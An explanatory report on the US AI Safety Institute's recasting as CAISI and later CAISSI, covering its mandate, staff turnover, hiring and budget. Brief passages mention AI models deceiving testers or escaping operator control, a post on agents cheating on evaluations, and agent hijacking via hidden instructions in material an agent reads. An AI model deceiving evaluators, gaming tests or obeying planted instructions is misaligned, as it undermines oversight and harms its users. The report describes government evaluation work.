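# What the US AI Safety Institute passed on to CAISI: staff, budget, agreements, guidance and testing capacity

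## What the AI Safety Institute was and what the 2025 recasting changed

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a unit of the US Department of Commerce that tested advanced artificial intelligence models and wrote voluntary guidance on their risks. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Here, "the center" refers to the unit under all three names.

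The organisation's written duties have changed less than its name, but every change has shifted them towards national security and competition with foreign developers. Its staff, money and access to models each have a separate history.

### A testing body inside a measurement agency

NIST was founded in 1901. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National, in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), credits it with setting American standards for data encryption, cellular networks and the internet. NIST publishes measurements and standards, but it is not a regulator, and using them is mostly voluntary.

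*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts NIST with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. NIST can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer gives it access, and it cannot impose requirements afterwards.

Officials who gave NIST the job pointed to its experience. The agency had already written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and the opening remarks at the institute's workshop on 17 November 2023 presented the new body as a continuation of that work (NIST, 2023). The problems the institute set out to address also suited NIST because they involved measurement. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed among them the lack of standardized metrics for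 the most advanced models and of mature methods for testing them. Before anyone can set a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen, someone needs a test that gives consistent results. The lack of enforcement power may even have helped at the start, since a developer risks little by lending a model to an agency that cannot fine it, though the developer can also stop lending.

The institute came into being by executive action. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit*. It would carry out responsibilities that the order had assigned to Commerce, according to the Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023),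 and its first tasks were these:

- to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models;
- to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content;
- to provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks and deal with known harms.

Congress played no part in creating the institute, which the department set up within NIST at the President's direction. Because no statute fixed its name, duties or existence, a later secretary could change all of them by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

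Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, summarized the mission in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) as advancing AI safety across the whole range of risks, including those to individual rights, public safety and national security. That breadth is the main point to compare with the 2025 text. In October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's hub for testing advanced models through a National Security Memorandum.

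Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel developers to report their safety test results and their plans for training powerful models. People sometimes attribute this power to the institute, but the reports went to the department, and the institute's own dealings with developers were voluntary throughout.

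### What existed in January 2025

In the autumn of 2024 the department took stock of its AI work in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). With the additions of the following weeks, the institute that the Trump administration took over in January 2025 had:

- a leadership team, which Raimondo had begun to appoint under Elizabeth Kelly as first director;
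- technical staff, some of them in the San Francisco area;
- testing agreements with two leading AI developers;
- a consortium of about 280 outside organizations;
- voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI and of powerful general-purpose models, part of it still in draft;
- the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of federal agencies that the institute had convened in November 2024;
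- a network of partner institutes abroad, among them the British one, UK AISI;
- a small budget.

The US AI Safety Institute had also worked with UK AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute had everything it needed to operate, but most of it was only months old.

### Five months without a mandate

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order as a hindrance to innovation, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own AI order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed three presidential advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's. The institute's creation was one of those actions. The revocation left the institute in place but removed the order it existed to carry out, and nobody published a replacement mandate until June.

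The institute was absent from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and it narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, as Axios reported in May in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. But its work continued, and a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to model developers, also dates from February 2025.

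Axios got the name in its headline from two unnamed sources. One of them had seen an early draft of a press release, which left the institute with largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. One person's account of an early draft is thin evidence, but the final text supports much of it. The administration kept most of the work but dropped the word "safety", which was still in the draft name.

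### The statement of 3 June 2025, duty by duty

Lutnick gave the new center a general role and six duties. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its general role was to be the main contact in government for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested or want to do joint research on them. The six duties compare with the institute's earlier mission as follows.

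| Duty in June 2025 | Nearest equivalent in 2023–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Kept, without "safety" |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical ones | Agreements with two developers; testing before release | Kept, over a narrower range of risks |
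| Assessments of US and adversary systems, of the adoption of foreign systems and of international competition | None in the published mission | Added |
| Assessments of security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None in the published mission | Added |
| Work with defense, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence bodies on evaluations | The same kind of work, under the 2024 memorandum and through the TRAINS Taskforce | Kept |
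| Resistance to burdensome foreign regulation of US technology; US dominance of international standards | Alignment of work with partner institutes abroad | Turned around |

The second duty was the core of the institute's work, and it has changed little. Developers still volunteer their models, and the center still looks for dangerous capabilities in them. The duty is narrower because the center is now told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The three risks Lutnick named are examples, so others can be included, but the duty covers only capabilities that may threaten national security. It does not cover individual rights, and it covers public safety only where that overlaps with national security.

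The new wording mentions covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems, a gap in Lutnick's statement that has since come to matter more. An American model that deceives its testers or escapes its operator's control would have to fall under one of the other headings, presumably as a security problem. The staff have still addressed the subject, and the center's research blog includes a post titled *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

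The third and fourth duties extended the center's testing to rivals' models. The institute had tested models that developers chose to share. The center may not need an agreement to test a rival's model, because some Chinese companies publish their model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. It can therefore continue this testing even if every American developer stops cooperating. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, falls under these duties.

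The sixth duty of Lutnick's center, to represent American interests against foreign rules, departs furthest from the old mission. In 2024 the department wanted the network of institutes to move towards common or compatible safety evaluations and policies. The two aims can coexist, since technicians may run a joint test while their governments argue over regulation, but the duties no longer include cooperation with allied institutes.

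Lutnick's list of duties also drops authenticating AI-generated content and creating test environments for outside researchers, and it omits academia and civil society, which the founding announcement had named as partners. These omissions do not prove that the work ended. NIST itself, for example, had launched a challenge on detecting AI-generated content by late 2024, so work on that subject was not confined to the institute's own mission.

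Lutnick also justified the change by complaining of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security, and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This reason fits the institute poorly, because its testing was voluntary and it had no power to limit anyone. The compulsory part of Biden's policy was reporting to Commerce under the Defense Production Act, which the department had proposed to make quarterly, and that was separate from the institute's testing.

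FedScoop wrote at the time, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, that the body's primary role looked "more or less the same". That was a fair description of its daily work, which was to test models, deal with industry and help write voluntary standards. It is less accurate for the range of harms the center should look for, and least accurate for its role abroad. The center's place in the organization did not change. A week after the statement, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told the agency's advisory committee that the center would stay within NIST and work with the AI programs of its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), according to his slides (Burkhardt (2025), *NIST Announcements*).

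### From "AI" to "SI"

The second renaming came instead from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump objected to the word "artificial". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes him as saying that the technology is "not artificial" and is very powerful.

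Two clauses limit the order's effect, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, so the order gave the center no reason to reopen its agreements with developers. The term "super intelligence" also covers the same technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, until Congress or the President adopts another definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one.

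In NIST documents, "SI" simply means AI, so the new term doesn't imply anything about what the systems can do. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 24 November, for instance, the center released a draft for public comment titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

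Trump's order does not mention the center. NASA has been rewriting its communications and digital systems for the same reason, as Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. NIST had renamed its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) by 30 September, the day after the signing, and on 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* already used the name CAISSI. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but whoever chose the new name also added "advancing" and moved innovation ahead of standards.

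The center's duties stayed the same when its name changed. On 24 November 2026, NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the same six duties in the same order as Lutnick's announcement seventeen months earlier, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page still described the center's role as industry's contact in the future tense ("will").

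The order about terminology does not explain one edit. In 2025 Lutnick twice named ITL as the center's partner, once for voluntary standards and once for international ones, and the 2026 page replaces both mentions with "NIST staff". The change may reflect a new division of AI work within NIST, or an editor may only have wanted a shorter sentence. Either way, the center's duties are the same, so its written mandate in late 2026 matches that of June 2025.

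### Mandate and capacity

A government AI tester's capacity to carry out its mandate depends on five things: people able to test, access to models, methods, money, and freedom to report. Any of these can become inadequate even if the tester's published mission stays the same.

Staff come first because evaluating AI models is specialized work. An evaluation tests how a model performs on chosen tasks so that others can judge it or compare it with rival models. A pre-deployment evaluation is done before the model's public release. Staff have to design the tasks, run them and recognize when a model has done well for the wrong reason. Some tasks require knowledge of chemistry, biology or computer intrusion that few AI specialists have.

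The center can test a model with published weights by downloading it. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's consent, normally given in a voluntary testing agreement that sets the terms for evaluation and research. A federal laboratory can also work with an outside party through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a long-standing legal arrangement for joint research that involves no purchase or grant.

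Methods include the tests themselves and the equipment to run them. In October 2026, the partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark, or standardized test, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale withheld the questions from public release because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Equipment is a harder constraint. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, said the government's current capacity was insufficient for the gravest risks and proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities and specialist staff. The memo is advocacy, but a new mandate alone would not supply the facilities or staff it calls for.

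The center gets its money mainly from appropriations, the sums Congress provides for a stated purpose in a fiscal year (October to September). In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's allocation was $10 million a year.

Freedom to report is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a center without it can go on testing as before. In the car example, the public gets the crash data. But if the center's staff find a serious flaw in a model and tell only the developer or only the White House, then buyers, Congress and outside researchers learn nothing from the test.

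## Who left, where they went and who remained

Most of the AI Safety Institute's founding leaders left around the change of administration in early 2025. Paul Christiano, who ran its testing, stayed, as did most of the staff at first. Few public documents name those staff, so what happened to them after March 2025 is much harder to establish.

### The team of 2024

The institute grew from a handful of people to about two dozen within a few months. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, was its senior adviser from April 2024. In a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalled that he was roughly the fifth person to join and that 20 to 25 people attended a staff retreat that summer. This is a rough estimate, since it relies on his memory and new colleagues were still arriving at the time.

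Reich attributed the institute's small size to a lack of money. Congress had given it no funds of its own, so it had to build its team from what he called "couch change" in the department's existing budget. The same department could hire a much bigger team under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. Reich thought one of his chief qualifications was that he was on loan from Stanford and cost the government nothing.

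Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi as leaders of the institute in February 2024 and five more in April, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Conrad Stosz joined that month on a temporary assignment and became head of policy in August, MeriTalk reported.

| Leader and post in 2024 | Came from | Departure | Later post |
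|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, director | White House | 5 February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, by December 2025 |
| Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | NIST | By 10 March 2025 | Director of the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution |
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center | Still an adviser to the center in September 2026 | Executive director of the Alignment Research Center; board of the OpenAI Foundation |
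| Adam Russell, chief vision officer | University of Southern California | Date unconfirmed | University of Southern California, on loan to the National Science Foundation |
| Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration | Probably by July 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Rob Reich, senior adviser | Stanford University | 17 January 2025 | Stanford University |
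| Mark Latonero, head of international engagement | White House science office | Apparently still at NIST in November 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Conrad Stosz, head of policy | White House budget office | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Dates and destinations

Reich left on the Friday before the inauguration. He told an audience that he had seriously considered staying, but he was doing the job during a sabbatical and wanted the remaining months for other projects. He also could not tell in January what would become of the institute. He planned to return to full duties at Stanford that September.

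Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving on 5 February, about a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). By December she was at Anthropic, one of the two developers that had signed testing agreements with the institute under her direction. In Fortune, Kelly (2025) wrote about bringing AI to nonprofits, which is deployment work rather than testing.

On 30 January, before Kelly left, the Washington think tank Brookings announced that Tabassi would start there on 10 March (Brookings, 2025). She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and was the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so she took with her much of the agency's experience in writing AI guidance.

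It is unclear how long Tabassi was the institute's chief technology officer. The Brookings announcement describes her as NIST's chief AI adviser and does not mention the institute, while Reich gave the technology title to Christiano. Either Reich misremembered or Christiano took over the role, formally or in practice, before Tabassi left NIST.

Russell returned to the University of Southern California but is working for the government again. According to *Adam Russell*, a profile published by the university's Information Sciences Institute, he is on loan to the National Science Foundation, where he leads an initiative called X-Labs. He had come to the AI Safety Institute on the same kind of loan to write its strategic vision. Before that, the University of Maryland had lent him to help start a federal health research agency.

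The evidence is weaker for Campbell and Latonero. NIST's staff pages have a label in brackets after each name, and "Fed" marks a federal employee. The brackets are empty on NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, the page of a director known to have left. They were also empty on NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* in a July 2025 copy, so Campbell had probably left NIST by then. The empty brackets don't show whether Campbell left the government or moved to another agency, and Campbell had come to NIST from another agency in the same department.

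A November 2025 copy of NIST's *Mark Latonero* (2022) still labelled him "Fed". The text beneath the label dated from April 2024 and still gave his job at the AI Safety Institute, which had been renamed in June 2025. The label is fair evidence that NIST still employed him, but it does not show that he was still responsible for international work. Stosz's departure and next post are both unconfirmed.

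The confirmed departures were mostly senior leaders and staff who worked with people outside the institute. Kelly coordinated the institute with the rest of the department, and Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society organizations. Reich had been gone for more than four months when Lutnick's June 2025 statement did not name civil society among the center's partners. He was no longer there to object, though his departure cannot explain the omission.

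### Christiano's narrower role

Christiano is the clearest example of continuity. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and launched a project to test advanced models independently, which is now part of METR, another nonprofit. His job at the institute was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for capabilities relevant to national security.

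Christiano says on his web page that he was technical lead of the institute and then of CAISI, so he was still leading the technical work after June 2025. He has since become ARC's executive director and a technical adviser to CAISI, on an unconfirmed date. NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024) still carried the federal label in January 2026, but it also still gave his original title, so it does not help to date the change.

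In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Reports differ on whether he had left the center by then. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said in the past tense that he "served" there, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser. The Foundation is more likely to be right, because its announcement also says that he will recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which he would not need to do if he had left.

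His recusal covers every developer's models, presumably because a rival's results also matter to OpenAI. As of September 2026, the center's most experienced tester therefore remained on staff and could advise on other subjects, but he could not evaluate models, the work for which Raimondo hired him.

His new position does give him some influence over safety at one developer. He sits on the Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees practices across OpenAI, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. But the committee answers to the Foundation's board, not to the government.

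### The cuts to probationary employees

In early 2025 the administration dismissed probationary employees at many federal agencies. Probation is the trial period at the start of a federal job, usually one year but two in some posts, when employees have few rights to appeal a dismissal. Such cuts affect the newest employees, regardless of the work they do.

The institute was unusually exposed to cuts to probationary staff. Someone hired in April 2024 had served only ten months when Kelly left, and most of the team had joined later. Staff who had moved from other federal agencies may have already completed their probation, and people on loan from universities were in a separate category. But most of the engineers and scientists the institute had recruited directly would have been on probation.

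In March 2025, Reich worried that these dismissals might unintentionally "disembowel" the institute. He said that, as far as he knew, this had not happened and the "vast majority" of the staff were still there. The few who had left, he said, had chosen to go. Reich himself had left almost two months earlier, so his account is good evidence of staffing in January but only secondhand evidence for March.

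Axios reported in May 2025 that the institute had narrowly escaped DOGE. That report and Reich's talk show that the institute was threatened, and they suggest that few or none of its staff had lost their jobs as a result by the spring. Neither gives the number of dismissals at the institute, or the number planned or carried out across NIST. An agency-wide total would not show how many people the institute lost, because NIST has six laboratories and a team of two dozen could have been spared in a large cut or eliminated in a small one.

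The months of uncertainty also contributed to at least one departure. Reich, who was on loan from Stanford and faced no cut, gave the institute's unclear future as one of his reasons for leaving. Others with good offers elsewhere may have reasoned the same way, and a count of dismissals would not include such departures.

### How the center employs people

NIST's recruitment notice of 19 December 2025, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, offers federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as ways to join. These differ in who pays and in how easily the government or anyone else can end them.

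Permanent federal employees are the hardest to dismiss. Once they have completed probation, an agency must show poor performance or misconduct, or carry out a formal reduction in force, and they can usually appeal. These protections don't keep people from leaving, and Tabassi, who had more job security than almost anyone else at the institute, was among the first to go.

Pay is part of the reason. In a 2026 estimate, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for a much larger center, assumed a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the government's general pay scale (GS-15, top step) in Washington. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 a year per employee. IFP expects senior researchers and team leaders to need more than the scale allows, which NIST can pay under special authorities for scientific and senior posts. According to Reich,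 someone at the 2024 retreat thanked the staff for giving up much better pay in industry. Reich objected to the tone because he thought public service on such an important technology needed no consolation, but he did not dispute the difference in pay.

Fixed-term federal jobs are easier to end than permanent ones because the agency can let an appointment expire on its set date instead of dismissing anyone. The December notice does not specify how many of the center's federal posts are permanent.

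The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities, nonprofits and other governments to lend people to a federal agency. An assignment normally lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The home institution may keep paying all or part of the salary, which is how a body with very little money could afford a Stanford professor. These loans don't depend on an appropriation, so a budget cut need not end them. But the lender may want its employee back, and the agency can end the loan without the procedures that protect career officials. Russell's record shows that these arrangements are temporary and that the same person may return repeatedly.

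Federal agencies also lend staff to one another, though the home agency can recall an employee when its own priorities change. Stosz probably came on such a loan, since he moved from the White House budget office on a temporary assignment before taking a permanent post. IFP regards both kinds of loan as stopgaps that could not supply enough people for even a minimal version of the center.

Guest researchers usually stay on the payroll of a university or company and work at NIST under an agreement. Outside money also supports fellows. An AI policy fellowship from Princeton University supports Ryan Steed, a research scientist at the center with a doctorate in machine learning and public policy, according to his web page, *Ryan Steed*. IFP's *Jason Liang* describes Liang as both a technology fellow at the think tank and a member of the center's technical staff who evaluates models for national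 security risks. IFP thus has a fellow inside the center whose budget it wants Congress to raise, a connection relevant to reading its estimates.

These arrangements let a small agency hire people it could not otherwise afford. They also make the center's capacity depend partly on decisions at Stanford, Princeton or a think tank, and trained staff leave on schedules unrelated to the center's needs. IFP proposes that Congress pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation for NIST. The foundation could use money from industry and philanthropy to fund fellowships on a larger scale, which would bring in more people, but their positions would be just as temporary.

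### Who carried on

By March 2026 the center had a new chief of staff, Andrew Kane, who introduces its work in slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee. Campbell, who previously held the job, had probably left by July 2025. The slides list ITL's AI program separately, under its own head, so counting everyone at NIST who works on AI would overstate the center's staff.

Public sources name at least two teams within the center, Applied Systems and Partnerships. In December 2025, the Applied Systems team published a post on open questions in the science of AI measurement. Steed had announced the previous August that he was joining the team, and NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), a staff page created in June 2026, lists another research scientist there. A vacancy notice mentions the Partnerships team, whose work includes technical guidelines. Neither name appears in Raimondo's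 April 2024 announcement, which covered only the leadership, so it is unclear whether these teams are new or continue older groups.

The 2024 roster has eight leaders. Besides the center's directors, the sources on 2025 and 2026 name Christiano, Kane, Steed, Casabianca and Liang, and only Christiano is on both lists. This overlap doesn't show how many staff stayed, because the roster lists leaders and the later names are mostly ordinary staff. An engineer who joined in the summer of 2024 and is still testing models today would be on neither list.

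Individual names on technical documents would allow a better comparison, but the summaries on NIST's list of the center's publications from 2024 to 2026 name only the institute, the center or the Applied Systems team. The overlap in core technical staff therefore cannot be given as a percentage.

The method would have weaknesses even with full lists of authors. Mark Latonero's staff page, for example, lists two versions of a federal plan for global engagement on AI standards. One credits Jesse Dunietz, Elham Tabassi, Latonero and Kamie Roberts, and the other credits Dunietz, Latonero and Kathleen Roberts. Tabassi's absence from the second list would fit her departure if that version is the later one. A program that matched names would count Kamie and Kathleen Roberts as two people, although they are very probably the same person. A name on a document also shows only that someone contributed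 to it at some point, perhaps months before it came out, and that person may have left in the meantime. Staff who test models for national security risks may never sign anything public.

The center's work on agent hijacking is some indirect evidence that engineers from the institute stayed. In January 2025 the institute published experiments on these attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make the agent act for the attacker. The center later built an automated system that searches for such attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST's slides from March 2026 present both as parts of one program. Continuing the work would have been easier with some of the same engineers, but a new team could have started from the code the institute had released for its first experiments.

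Reich's March 2025 statement is still the best direct evidence that the technical staff remained, but it covers only the first weeks of the new administration. Christiano remained past June 2025 as CAISI's technical lead, and the center's continued output makes a complete collapse of the staff unlikely. It is unknown what most of the two dozen people at the retreat are doing now.

### Recruitment since late 2025

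The December 2025 notice called for a much wider range of skills than a team of two dozen is likely to have had. It listed software engineers, AI researchers, computational and structural biologists, and experts in cybersecurity, biosecurity and measurement. It described the center as a startup within government and offered posts in San Francisco and Washington. The center needed these people because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given it seventeen tasks.

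The notice's examples of work explain the range. Besides tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, the center planned to study how much AI raises people's productivity and to check whether one language model can reliably grade another's answers. The last two call for statisticians more than security experts. IFP adds that running a ready-made benchmark is the smaller part of an evaluation. Staff also have to try different setups to find a model's highest performance, and they may need to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check a result.

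In early 2026 the Partnerships team advertised for a computer scientist to develop technical guidelines on evaluation, security and the protocols that AI agents use. The notice appeared on FreshGovJobs, a site that reposts federal vacancies. NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, citing "a severe shortage of candidates" for such jobs. That phrase is partly a legal formula, since an agency normally needs a shortage or a critical need to use the authority, but it still means that the center could hire quickly and was short of qualified people.

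At the meeting in March 2026, NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The slides do not show how many people worked at the center, how many positions were vacant or how many people had answered the December notice. Few hires since the institute became CAISI can be identified by name. Steed joined in August 2025, and Casabianca's staff page dates from June 2026. Liang's starting date is unconfirmed.

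Meanwhile, the center kept losing senior staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, whom the administration had appointed director in April 2026, resigned in July. In October, CNA reported that officials from the center were to move to the White House. The number of researchers and engineers who left in the same period is unknown.

### Lost to the state, or still testing elsewhere?

The leaders' destinations do not fit very well with either of two possible accounts of the departures. One is that the government lost expertise. The other is that the expertise moved to laboratories and nonprofits, where the same people still test models and the public still benefits.

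Kelly, Tabassi and Reich took knowledge out of government. Kelly had overseen the first agreements with developers and Tabassi had decades of experience at NIST, and such knowledge is hard to pass on through documents. But judging by their job descriptions, Kelly and Reich were not testers, and Tabassi's known achievements are in standards and measurement, so the center mainly lost leadership and outside contacts. Russell is now at another federal agency, so his departure is hardly a loss to the government, though he no longer works on AI testing.

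None of the confirmed destinations in this group is a job testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the group offers even less support for the argument that testing skill simply moved elsewhere. Kelly works on deployment, Tabassi directs policy research and Reich went back to teaching. Christiano's nonprofit comes closest, as it develops methods for analyzing the internals of neural networks, which may one day improve evaluations. The argument could still be true of the engineers below them, whose later employers are mostly unknown.

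Even if some of those engineers now test models at OpenAI or Anthropic, tests inside a company may not replace government ones. Reich argued that developers accepted government testing because it let them say credibly that they were not grading their own homework. An evaluator who moves to a developer may run the same test with more computing power and better access to the model, but the result then belongs to the company and nobody outside has checked it.

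IFP also says that developers keep much of what they know about their most advanced models secret for competitive reasons, and that what becomes public reaches specialists more than officials. Officials therefore need their own staff who can judge what companies tell them. If the best evaluators work for developers, the government may understand less than before, even if the country has as much testing skill.

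Nonprofits are a better substitute because they do not sell the models they test. The center has research and data agreements with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organization RAND and others. According to NIST's slides, such agreements give the center access to private benchmarks, so some outside expertise does reach it. But the center still needs staff who can run the benchmarks and interpret the results, and some of its work with defense and intelligence agencies involves classified information that most outside evaluators cannot see.

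People have also joined from nonprofits and industry. Christiano came to the institute from a nonprofit, and Liang was a product manager at Scale AI, then a fellow in the House of Representatives, before he joined the center. With so much turnover, short tenures may do more harm than any single departure. Kelly stayed for a year, Reich for nine months and Fall for about three months, which left each of them little time to train a successor.

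## The budget from 2024 to the 2027 request

Congress has set aside about $10 million a year for the center since FY2024, under both administrations. President Trump asked for nearly three times as much for FY2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress had not passed that year's budget by early December. A loan raised the center's funds to about $15 million a year for FY2025 and FY2026 only.

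### How money reaches the center

The President sends Congress a budget request for each fiscal year, and Congress sets the amounts in appropriations acts. NIST's laboratories and the center share one large account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. The act sets the account's total, and the appropriations committees explain how they want NIST to divide it in an accompanying report or joint statement. These instructions usually lack the force of law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees write the next year's budget.

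The joint statement for FY2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" of it for the center. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and still comply. The other $45 million is for AI research elsewhere in NIST.

NIST then allocates the money itself in a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of the account between purposes, so they could take money from other laboratories to enlarge the center without waiting for Congress.

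### Requests and appropriations by year

President Biden sent his FY2024 request before the institute existed, so the request could not have named it. The amount he sought for the institute in FY2025 is unconfirmed, but Congress did not enlarge the account to pay for it. Excluding the local projects that members of Congress add, the account held $857.2 million in FY2024, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the same amount in FY2025, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

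That fits Reich's memory of an institute living on "couch change", but it seems to conflict with a July 2026 FedScoop article, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which reported that the center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The two accounts can both be right if the $10 million had to come out of money NIST already had, as it did in FY2026.

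Trump's first request, for FY2026, contained no increase for any NIST program. It would have cut $150 million from the laboratories' account, although NIST named AI as a priority within what remained. Congress rejected that cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee put research funding in the final bill at $1.25 billion, but $405.3 million of that was for local projects. The rest came to $843.9 million, $13.3 million less than the year before.

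| Fiscal year | Requested for the center | Set aside by Congress | Available to the center | Laboratory account without local projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing by name | $10 million | Unconfirmed | $857.2 million |
| 2025 | Unconfirmed | $10 million | About $15 million, with half the loan | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | No increase for any NIST program | Up to $10 million | $11.0 million from NIST, plus half the loan | $843.9 million |
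| 2027 | $28.0 million | Nothing final by early December 2026 | About the FY2026 rate, under a stopgap law | $729.2 million requested |

The amounts set aside for FY2024 and FY2025 come from FedScoop's report, so they are less certain than those for later years, which come from budget documents. The $15 million for FY2025 is calculated from that report and IFP's account of the loan.

### Why the press, NIST and IFP give different figures

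The press and members of Congress cite $10 million for the center, which is the amount in the joint statement. Gates and Szakal, who presented NIST's budget in June 2026, started from $11.0 million. NIST's FY2026 figure for all its AI work, $56.0 million, is also $1 million above the joint statement's. Subtracting the center's share leaves $45 million in both cases. The most likely explanation is that NIST added about $1 million of its flexible money to the center.

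IFP reaches $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs for civilian agencies, to the $10 million from Congress. The loan predates the institute's change to CAISI in June 2025 and was for tools to evaluate AI models, tests of models and safeguards, and guidance on using AI safely in government. IFP has good reason to include it, since this is the center's ordinary work. Replacing the $10 million from Congress with NIST's figure of $11.0 million would bring the total to $16 million.

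The loan is not dependable funding, because the center may have to repay it. In February 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) began to require agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and in May 2025 it shifted towards full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. The terms of the center's loan are unconfirmed. Unless some of the loan was still unspent, the center began FY2027 with about a third less money than it had the year before.

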